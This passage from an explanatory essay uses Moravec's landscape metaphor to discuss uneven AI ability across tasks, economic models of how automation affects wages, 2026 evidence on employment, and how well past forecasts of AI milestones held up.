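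The success rates are also hard to compare with human ability. The judges never rated answers by people, so nobody knows how often a colleague's first draft would have passed without edits. If the figure were 70 percent, models that score 70 percent would already match people.

Leaving out physical work distorts the comparison between occupations. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69 percent, and legal work the lowest, at 50 percent. The study covers only the parts of a mechanic's job that involve text, and those tend to be short and simple, so the higher rate doesn't show that models are better mechanics than lawyers. The slopes also varied, from a drop of 0.39 in personal care to no detectable drop in about half of the occupational groups.

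OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since given figures for a different kind of real work, the research tasks that the company's staff give to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results.

| Estimated human time | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
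| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

As in the MIT study, the gain was similar in both bands, but it came much faster. The leading models in the MIT study would have needed almost three years to add 1 to their log-odds of success. The slope against task duration looks more like METR's, or steeper. Between the midpoints of the two bands, the log-odds of success in October fell by about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in duration. Two bands give only a rough estimate of a slope, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. Still, long tasks seem to be considerably harder for machines when the result has to work.

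Extending the line through those two points puts the agents' 50 percent horizon at a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's test stops being reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's test are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

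Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the project, while an insider might do the same job in a fraction of the time. The rest presumably arises because everyday work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten goals and other people. A model can have a time horizon of many hours on self-contained programming problems but two hours on its own developers' everyday work, so no single duration describes its ability.

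### Jagged ability

Writers on AI call this unevenness "jagged". Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 working paper about an experiment with 758 management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on most tasks. On one business problem, which the researchers chose because it lay just beyond the model's ability, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The consultants couldn't easily tell the two kinds of task apart. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve hard mathematical problems but wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

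In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested several generations of three families of language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and had people judge how hard the questions were. Questions that were harder for people were generally harder for the models too, but the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty. The larger models improved more on hard questions than on easy ones, and they gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had declined to answer. People checking the answers often missed the errors.

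The one-level formula can't produce such results. Under it, the chance of failing an easy task shrinks toward zero as θ rises, so a machine that does hard sums well should almost never get an easy one wrong. But in the *Nature* study, the curve seemed to level off below 100 percent. The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones rarely fail at simple sums.

Machine ability has remained uneven in harder work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of the tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but at 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats this as a weakness in core software engineering. The gap is 2.4 in log-odds, more than twice what the agents gained on two-to-four-hour tasks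 between March and October. Both kinds of work belong to the same job at the same company, and Moravec's map would put them in one place.

METR looked for a pattern in what models still do badly. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's test with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

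This fits Narayanan's point about feedback, since a program can check code and proofs immediately, while it may take months to learn whether a research direction was right. If feedback is the main cause, machine ability should vary with how easily a program can check the result, at least as much as with how good people are at the task. But people struggle to judge philosophical arguments consistently, so a low score might partly mean that the model's answers differed from the judgments of the particular people who set the standard.

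Whether ability looks jagged also depends on how difficulty is measured. A model that can prove theorems but not make coffee seems erratic because people learn to make coffee first. On a scale based on what is hard for machines, people would look equally strange, since they recognize faces instantly but struggle with long division. Epoch's analysis uses a scale of this kind, and much of the unevenness disappears. Moravec's hills already represent this sort of jaggedness. The success rates of 79 and 25 percent are a bigger problem for his picture, because how well people do those two tasks gave no reason to expect a gap between them.

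### Tasks that no person does

A map of human skills leaves out everything people can't do. The best-known example in AI is predicting the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Nobody can tell the shape by reading the sequence of amino acids. Biologists can work it out by experiment, for instance by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, but this may take months or years.

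In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network made by DeepMind, predicted the shapes of about two-thirds of the proteins in an international contest roughly as accurately as an experiment would have. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The closest thing to a human competitor was Foldit, a computer game whose players fold proteins by hand. In 2011 they worked out the structure of a viral enzyme, which scientists had failed to do for over a decade, but they relied on the game to calculate how stable each fold would be.

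If height means how good people are at a task, this task lies at the very bottom of the landscape, below arithmetic, and should have been submerged in the 1940s. In one sense it was, since the first computers were no worse at it than people. But machines became useful at it only in 2020, more than two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Human skill can't predict that date because the task was hard for everybody, and matching people means very little when no one is good at the task.

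Moravec knew that computers did work of this kind. He expected the largest machines to go on solving physical and mathematical problems "nothing else can touch", and his flood passage mentions the snowstorms and tornadoes that emerge from the arithmetic of weather simulations. He wrote that people rarely call this intelligence, but he thought such "artificial reality" might be an even more profound idea than artificial intelligence. He left it out of the landscape, although it is among the boundless range of tasks he thought computers could potentially do. Weather simulations can therefore become vastly more accurate without raising the water level anywhere on his map.

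## What happens to human work as machines take over tasks

Machines that simulate storms or predict protein shapes replace few workers, because hardly anyone could do those jobs unaided. Employment depends more on the tasks at the shoreline, which people and machines do equally well for the same cost. Moravec expected machines to drive people out of one line of work after another. Economists who have studied the same picture think that as machines take over more tasks, wages for the work they can't yet do can rise for a long time and then fall quickly.

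### Hanson's shoreline

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson applied the flood metaphor to economics. He compared the tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, to high ground, and the tasks that machines do best to an ocean. The shoreline moves inland as machines get smarter or cheaper.

A machine that takes over a task replaces the people who did it. But most tasks in an economy complement one another, so doing one better makes the others more valuable. In the 1920s machines took over much of the work of assembling cars. Cheap cars then sold in such numbers that a good design became far more valuable. Designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Average wages rise if the gains outweigh the losses and fall if they don't. Hanson thought the gains had usually been larger so far.

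Hanson expected the effect on human work to depend on the terrain. On a steep slope, a small rise in the water covers few new tasks, while the machines already at work improve and make the remaining human tasks more valuable. On a wide plateau, the same rise covers very many tasks. *Are Machines Replacing Humans?*, a blog post about a talk Hanson gave in 2010, asked whether the world had already reached such a plateau. Hanson replied in the comments that it hadn't, because less than 10 percent of world income went to the owners of machines. He thought the transition would take less than ten years once it came.

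Hanson expected a plateau because he thought the cheapest intelligent machines would be software copies of scanned human brains, which would be about as good as people at almost everything. Language models are much more uneven, so they are less likely to overtake people at most tasks all at once. But the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues found in office work looks like a plateau, because machines would become reliable at tasks of very different lengths at nearly the same time.

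Hanson's earlier paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models this mathematically. In one version of the model, each job has a number *a*, which is how many computers it takes to match one person. People keep the job as long as a person costs less than *a* computers. If *a* is 50 and a computer costs $1 an hour, a person can charge up to $50 an hour. If the price of computers halves, the limit drops to $25, and anyone who wants more has to find a job with a higher *a*.

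In Hanson's model, wages rise with the economy as long as computers do only a few jobs. Once computers can replace people at most jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which he assumed would halve every two years. On assumptions he considered conservative, world output would then double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who owned a constant share of the machines would get much richer even as their wages dwindled, but people who owned none would be in serious trouble.

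### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study how wages change as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform every task people can. They divide work into much smaller tasks than O*NET does. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces.

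Korinek and Suh rank all these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. This complexity is height in Tegmark's sense, and they cite Moravec's paradox to explain why it differs from how hard people find a task. The automation index is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given time. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do only those up to the index. The index grows exponentially, as computing power has.

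Wages in Korinek and Suh's basic model depend on Φ, the share of tasks below the index, and not on which tasks those are. The model would therefore work equally well if machines learned tasks in a different order, such as folding laundry before multiplying.

A production function gives the economy's total output, *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × [*K*^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + *L*^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

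Here *K* is capital, meaning machines of every kind, *L* is labor and *A* is general productivity. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Korinek and Suh assume σ is below 1, so tasks that get too little work hold back the whole economy, much as a delivery company with plenty of vans can't deliver more parcels without more drivers.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the formula much simpler:

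*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*)

Suppose there are 3 units of capital and 1 of labor, and productivity is 1. The wage is the extra output per unit of added labor when the amount added is very small.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital on each automated task | Labor on each human task | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One quarter | 12 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
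| Half | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing automated, the machines are useless. Workers have to cover every task, and they receive the entire output of 1.

When machines can do half of the tasks, workers can concentrate on the other half and put twice as much labor into each remaining task. Output triples. Each automated task now gets 6 units of work and each human task only 2, so the economy is short of labor. A little extra labor adds a lot of output, so employers bid the wage up to its peak of 2.25.

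As machines take over more than half of the tasks, workers crowd into fewer of them, and each extra worker adds less output. When machines do three quarters of the tasks, every task gets 4 units of work, whether from people or machines. Labor is no longer scarcer than capital, so a worker earns the same as a machine. The wage is back to 1, although the economy produces four times as much as at the start. Workers' share of output has fallen from three quarters at the halfway point to one quarter.

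Further automation leaves output at 4 and the wage at 1, even when machines can do everything. Some workers now do automated tasks alongside the machines, and in those tasks a unit of labor is worth as much as a unit of capital.

This example holds capital fixed, which is unrealistic because a rising return on machines would lead people to build more of them. If capital tripled to 9 when three quarters of the tasks were automated, the wage would rise from 1 to 4. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which leaves workers with fewer tasks of their own, and investment, which makes their labor scarce again. Once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 however much capital there is, because an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

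The fall in wages can come with little warning, even after decades of growth. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor and an elasticity of only 0.2, the wage climbs faster and faster until machines can do about 80 percent of the tasks, and soon afterwards it falls by about 85 percent.

### Whether the land has a highest point

Machines can eventually do everything only if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, or in Moravec's terms, if the land has a highest point. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. The brain's finite computing power suggests a limit. But if society reserves some tasks for people regardless of what machines can do, the effect on wages is the same as if there were no limit.

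If the landscape has a highest point, the automation index eventually passes it and wages collapse, no matter how much people save. If it has no highest point, wages can rise forever, as long as enough tasks remain at each stage for investment to keep up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent.

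Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | they rise with output, by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | everything within 20 years | they rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | everything within 5 years | they collapse after about 3 years |
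| Bout of automation | a large share quickly, with a long tail left over | they collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made in May 2023, so these dates aren't forecasts. The last scenario may be the most relevant to Moravec's landscape as it looked in 2026, when machines were taking over office work quickly but still had trouble with laundry. It implies that a collapse in wages need not be permanent, though workers would wait nine years for a recovery.

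Adding realistic features to the model can make the outlook for wages worse or better. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, its scarcity holds back investment and wages eventually fall, even in the business-as-usual scenario. If machines also speed up invention, productivity rises, and wages can recover even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh didn't combine these effects, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger.

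The basic model also assumes that any worker can do any task. In one extension, each worker can handle tasks only up to a certain complexity. Workers whose limit is below the automation index earn no more than a machine, while a shrinking group above it earns more and more. The order in which machines take over tasks then determines which workers fall behind first.

### Comparative advantage

Economists usually argue that, contrary to what the flood metaphor suggests, people could still have work to do once machines are better at everything. This is because trade depends on comparative advantage, or what each side gives up to do a task.

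Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or answer 20 telephone calls, while a person can write one report or answer one call. The machine is faster at both, but answering a call takes the machine as long as writing five reports and takes the person only as long as writing one. So it is efficient for the person to answer calls and the machine to write reports.

Comparative advantage ensures that people can do something useful, but not that they can live on what it pays. With the same numbers, if an hour of machine time costs $2, the machine can answer a call for 10 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to do it. Even the small gain from using a person can disappear if explaining the job and checking the result takes more machine time than doing it.

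The wage depends on how scarce machines are. A country can't copy its best workers, so it has to choose how they spend their time, but a company can run as many copies of a program as it has chips for. If chips remain expensive, companies will use them for more valuable work than answering the telephone, and people can charge more to do that job. If chips become very cheap, the limit on wages falls with the price of chips, as in Hanson's model.

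Horses had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but the number of horses and mules in the United States still fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because most of the work they could still do wasn't worth the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote for pensions, but neither makes their labor more valuable.

### New tasks

Moravec's landscape has a fixed area, whereas people keep inventing new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) compiled a database of new job titles from eight decades of US history. They found that most people now work in specialties that didn't exist before 1940. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modeled this process in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, automation takes tasks away from workers, but new and more complex tasks also appear, and people start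 with an advantage at these. If both happen at the same pace, workers can keep their share of income indefinitely.

Korinek and Suh accept that new jobs appear but argue that these jobs only recombine old, basic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what they want, writes a request, reads and judges the answer, and perhaps tries again. People could do all of these things long before language models existed, and a machine that can do each of them can probably do the new job too.

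History is a limited guide to what will happen to displaced workers. A clerk who lost a job adding up columns could still read messy handwriting and talk to customers, and could use those abilities in a job that machines couldn't do. If machines acquire the same general abilities, they can compete for a new job from its first day. New work might still favor people for a while, because machines learn from examples and a new job has few. But that advantage would last only as long as machines needed more examples than people do.

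### Chess after Deep Blue

A task may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Chess is a useful test of this because computers have played it better than any person for about twenty years.

Kasparov first responded to losing by working with the machines. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. For some years a person with a program could beat a program alone, but then programs improved so much that the person had little to add.

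Human chess did very well even after machines overtook the best players. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Audiences want to see what people can do under pressure, and they watch with an on-screen program that immediately flags the champion's mistakes.

However, human chess players are unusually well protected from competition with machines. Nobody needs good chess moves for anything outside the game, so machines that found better moves didn't take away the players' customers. By contrast, a company that pays for bookkeeping wants correct accounts and has no interest in watching a person produce them. Few chess players make a living from tournaments, and an economy can't consist mainly of people watching others compete.

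The preference for people matters more in work where the relationship is part of the service, as with the sympathetic replies that Rubin and colleagues tested. Hanson's model allows for such preferences. If services that only people can provide keep 5 percent of the economy's income, wages rise with output even after machines can do everything else. Wages would at first drop by four fifths, because labor's share of income would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. But output would double every 27 months, so wages would return to their old level in five to six years.

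Some tasks may stay with people for moral reasons. Many people would object to a machine sentencing someone to prison, even if its sentences were fairer, because they think a person should take responsibility for the decision. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when full automation is possible.

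Such protection may weaken as machines improve. If machines were clearly less biased than human judges, it would become harder to justify having humans judge defendants. The economic cost of holding back automation also grows. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, limiting automation to keep wages growing reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all of the output it could have had.

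### Why automation spreads slowly

Machines often take over a task long after they become able to do it, partly because of cost. Korinek and Suh point out that when machines suddenly learn many new tasks, companies may not have enough chips to automate them all, so people keep doing some of those tasks until the supply catches up.

Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, offered another explanation, which changes the landscape itself. He thinks automation spreads from each task to its neighbors, much as settlement spread in the United States. Settlers mostly moved to places near existing settlements, because remote farmers had nobody to buy their crops or sell them supplies. Settlement could therefore keep spreading for a long time without any improvement in farming.

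Tasks are neighbors in this sense if the same person usually does both, if one passes information or objects to the other, or if they happen close together. Automating one task tends to make its surroundings more regular and its information more standardized, which makes its neighbors easier to automate. For example, manufacturers printed bar codes on packages so that scanners could read prices at the checkout, and the same codes then let shops' computers track stock and order more.

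The heights in Moravec's landscape don't change as the water rises. In Hanson's version, automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate even if people and machines stay the same, as if the rising water wore down the ground next to it.

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US jobs were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the reports from pay, employment, two published indices of vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features from O*NET. Pay, employment and the indices explained about 15 percent of the variation, while the 25 best O*NET features explained about 55 percent.

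The best single predictor of automation was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which fits Hanson's theory, since such a worker already works alongside a machine. The features that predicted automation didn't change over the twenty years, but jobs became more suitable for it by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the ranking to the 63rd percentile.

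That shift is consistent with a colonization wave but doesn't prove one, because Scholl and Hanson didn't track whether automation spread from one task to the next. The average reported level of automation also didn't rise. Hanson acknowledges in his post *Automation* that the experts' standards may have drifted, so that a job they called highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. In that case, automation could have increased greatly without raising the reported average.

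Jobs that became more automated didn't on average lose pay or employment, and Scholl and Hanson concluded that workers had little to fear from an automation revolution. Their conclusion was reasonable for the twenty years they studied but a weak basis for a forecast. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, automation doesn't harm workers until it is far advanced. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that five more years of data had changed little, but most of those years also came before companies used language models widely.

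Language models may spread faster than earlier machines because they can work from ordinary emails and documents, so firms don't have to standardize the neighboring tasks first. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that the share of surveyed Danish firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. About half of the firms using AI said it hadn't been profitable yet. Using AI somewhere in a firm is also much easier than reorganizing the firm around it.

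### Jobs in 2026

By late 2026, white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below where its 2005 to 2019 trend would have put it, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

AI is only one possible cause. Higher interest rates discouraged hiring, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Most researchers try to separate these causes by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, using indices similar to Schaal's.

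The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in occupations exposed to AI compared with others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. In an August 2026 update, presented in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026), employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

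A gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of jobs have disappeared. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and 10 switch from the first group to the second, the groups become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18 percent, although everyone still has a job.

Some details suggest that AI is involved. The declines were largest where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to help them work. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on written knowledge, and experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge learned through practice. Erdil's theory would predict this, since machines have plenty of text to learn from but few records of what experienced workers have learned to notice. The gap also remained when the researchers left out technology companies and allowed for interest rates.

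Other details weaken the case for an AI effect. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to know how much of the gap AI caused.

Studies of individual firms can better isolate AI's effect because they can identify which firms use it. Bonin and colleagues followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's growth with its earlier growth and with that of similar firms that reported no AI use. By late 2025, the adopters employed about 11 percent fewer people than expected. The entire shortfall was in firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. It was 25 percent in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent in others. But firms choose whether to adopt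 AI, and managers already planning to hire fewer people might be more likely to buy it. The shortfall was too small to show up in Denmark's total employment.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink, partly avoids this problem by looking at foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI, because a branch's own circumstances are less likely to have influenced the parent company's decision. Using 154 million employment records from 41 countries, they found that junior workers made up a smaller share of staff after adoption, mainly because the branches employed more senior people and to a lesser extent because they employed fewer juniors. If this result holds up, a falling share of young workers can be a sign of Hanson's complementary effect as much as of replacement.

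In most of these studies, companies are so far hiring fewer young people for exposed work rather than dismissing existing staff, whereas Moravec wrote of the flood driving people out. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that US unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations because people were taking longer to find jobs, not because they were losing them faster. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, report a similar decline in permanent hiring of young people in France, though firms that use AI heavily employ about as many people in total as other firms.

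The effect on new graduates is harder to establish. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among graduates from the most exposed fields. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both results can be true, because Fairlie and Wu's main figures cover graduates of all subjects and could miss a rise in unemployment in a few fields. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may also take a lower-paid job elsewhere and never be unemployed, and the Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying industries.

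In Korinek and Suh's model, automation lowers wages through such moves, as displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. Everyone in the model has a job, so only pay adjusts, whereas in the Danish and ADP data employment has changed and pay has barely moved. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so hiring tends to change first. Stable wages in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that machines have left the value of human labor unchanged.

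## Forecasts of which skills machines would reach next

Displaced workers gain from moving to a new kind of work only if machines don't learn to do that work soon afterwards. For them, the order in which machines acquire skills matters at least as much as the date when machines can do everything. Moravec, two Oxford researchers, thousands of AI scientists and Erdil have all forecast parts of that order, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Only Erdil builds on Moravec's ideas, but the others also rank skills by difficulty and expect machines to acquire the easier ones first.

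### Moravec's robot generations

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each with roughly the computing power of a more intelligent animal.

| Years | Computing power | Animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | reptile | moving around and handling everyday objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | small mammal | learning from success and failure |
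| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | monkey | rehearsing actions in a simulation |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | human | reasoning |

Moravec had illustrated the differences between these classes of robot two years earlier with the example of making beef Stroganoff. If a reptile-class robot banged its elbow while chopping the meat, its owner would have to find it another place to work or ask the manufacturer for new software. A mammal-class robot would bang its elbow repeatedly and gradually learn to use the other hand. A monkey-class robot would practice in simulation and get it right the first time it actually cooked.

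Computers with 1,000 MIPS arrived on schedule, but the robots Moravec had expected by then did not. By 2010 people could buy a robot that vacuumed the floor, but not one that could also cook, weed the lawn and tune up a car. Such chores were still difficult for robots in 2026, even though some robots had abilities that Moravec had assigned to later generations. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots learned from their own attempts at folding laundry, and the drone that beat human champions had practiced in simulation.

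Reasoning, which Moravec put last, came before general skill with objects. He had partly allowed for this, because he expected a separate AI industry to work on reasoning while robots caught up with people in perception and movement. He thought the reasoning programs of about 2033 would be "quite superhuman", and in mathematics programs reached that level seven years sooner. But he also expected such programs to depend on robots for a neatly labeled description of the world, and ordinary software to get its understanding of physical things from robots. So far the transfer has mostly gone the other way, with companies training robots partly on text and images from the web.

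By 1999 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed for a humanlike robot to 100 million MIPS, more than thirty times his 1993 figure, yet he still expected such robots by 2040. Computers had begun to improve faster than he had assumed, which partly justifies keeping the date. But his forecast probably didn't depend much on the estimate, since he changed the estimate so much without changing the date.

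The landscape has roughly the opposite order, with reasoning well before movement, and it has turned out to be the better guide.

### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*, probably the best-known forecast of which jobs computers would take. They identified three engineering bottlenecks, meaning abilities that machines would have trouble acquiring:

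- perception and manipulation, especially in cluttered or cramped places
- creative intelligence, such as having original ideas
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked a group of machine learning researchers to help label 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine O*NET ratings related to abilities they considered hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70 percent made up 47 percent of US employment.

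Frey and Osborne's 47 percent was the share of jobs that machines could potentially do after an unspecified time, "perhaps a decade or two", though newspapers often reported it as a forecast of job losses. The probabilities measure how much an occupation resembled the ones that the group considered automatable in 2013. Other economists objected mainly to the size of the total. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs in 21 wealthy countries were automatable.

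Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation in transport, office support and factory work. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and this delay would protect jobs such as repair work. A later wave would reach jobs that need creative and social intelligence.

Of the three bottlenecks, perception and manipulation still limits machines the most. Creativity has mostly stopped limiting them in mathematics and short pieces of writing. Social intelligence no longer limits them in text, where they have outdone paid human persuaders, but it still protects work that depends on sensing a group's mood or keeping someone's trust. Frey and Osborne were right that office work was exposed to automation and that machines would become able to drive, but they put the last two stages in the wrong order.

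The individual probabilities show how far off the model could be. It gave mathematicians, software developers and writers a probability of about 4 or 5 percent, but roofers 90 percent and restaurant cooks 96 percent. One likely reason is that O*NET rates how much of an ability a job demands from people. Restaurant cooking requires manual skill that is hard for robots but common among people, so it may not stand out in the ratings. If so, the model's estimates reflected how difficult tasks are for people, which, according to Moravec's paradox, is a poor guide to how difficult they are for machines. This would also help explain Schaal's finding that most exposure indices from before language models disagree with newer ones.

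### Surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, about a fifth of those who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. The survey covered 32 tasks, and at least 24 people answered each question. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The team fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

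Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Grace wrote in AlexChalk's 2025 forum thread, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but the 2023 round still seems to be the latest with published dates for individual tasks.

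In June 2023, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander scored the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table extends his scoring to late 2026 for seven tasks. The 2016 dates come from the averaged curves and the 2022 dates are the medians Alexander reports, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
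| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 2022 | 2027 | not shown by late 2026 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest people in a 5-kilometer street race, on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | 2026, judging by a longer race |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 2032 | unclear |
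| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2027 | by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2037 | mostly met in 2026 |

The race result is inferred from a half-marathon. The robot that beat the human half-marathon record in 2026 averaged a pace that would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, and the men's road record for that distance is 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The last task is only mostly met because it requires machines to think up the theorems as well as prove them, whereas people posed the problems that OpenAI's models solved in October 2026.

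The 2016 survey's forecasts looked impressive for a while. By Alexander's count, the researchers had been too optimistic about six tasks and too pessimistic about six others, usually not by much. The 2022 survey did far worse. Machines accomplished nine of its tasks earlier than the researchers expected, and eight of those dates fell outside the range they were 90 percent sure of. Machines had accomplished some of the tasks before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers in 2022 did not expect a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT accomplished five more of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

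Alexander suggests that the respondents chose numbers that expressed how hard a task sounded. Easy-sounding tasks got about three years, medium ones five to ten, and very hard ones about fifty, whatever the year of the survey. Folding laundry fits this well, since respondents put it between five and six years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, in which the median answer for laundry was again five years, although only three people answered.

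The 2022 respondents also predicted the order poorly. The order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which machines accomplished the tasks. Both surveys placed the video game Angry Birds first or close to first, but machines still hadn't beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote.

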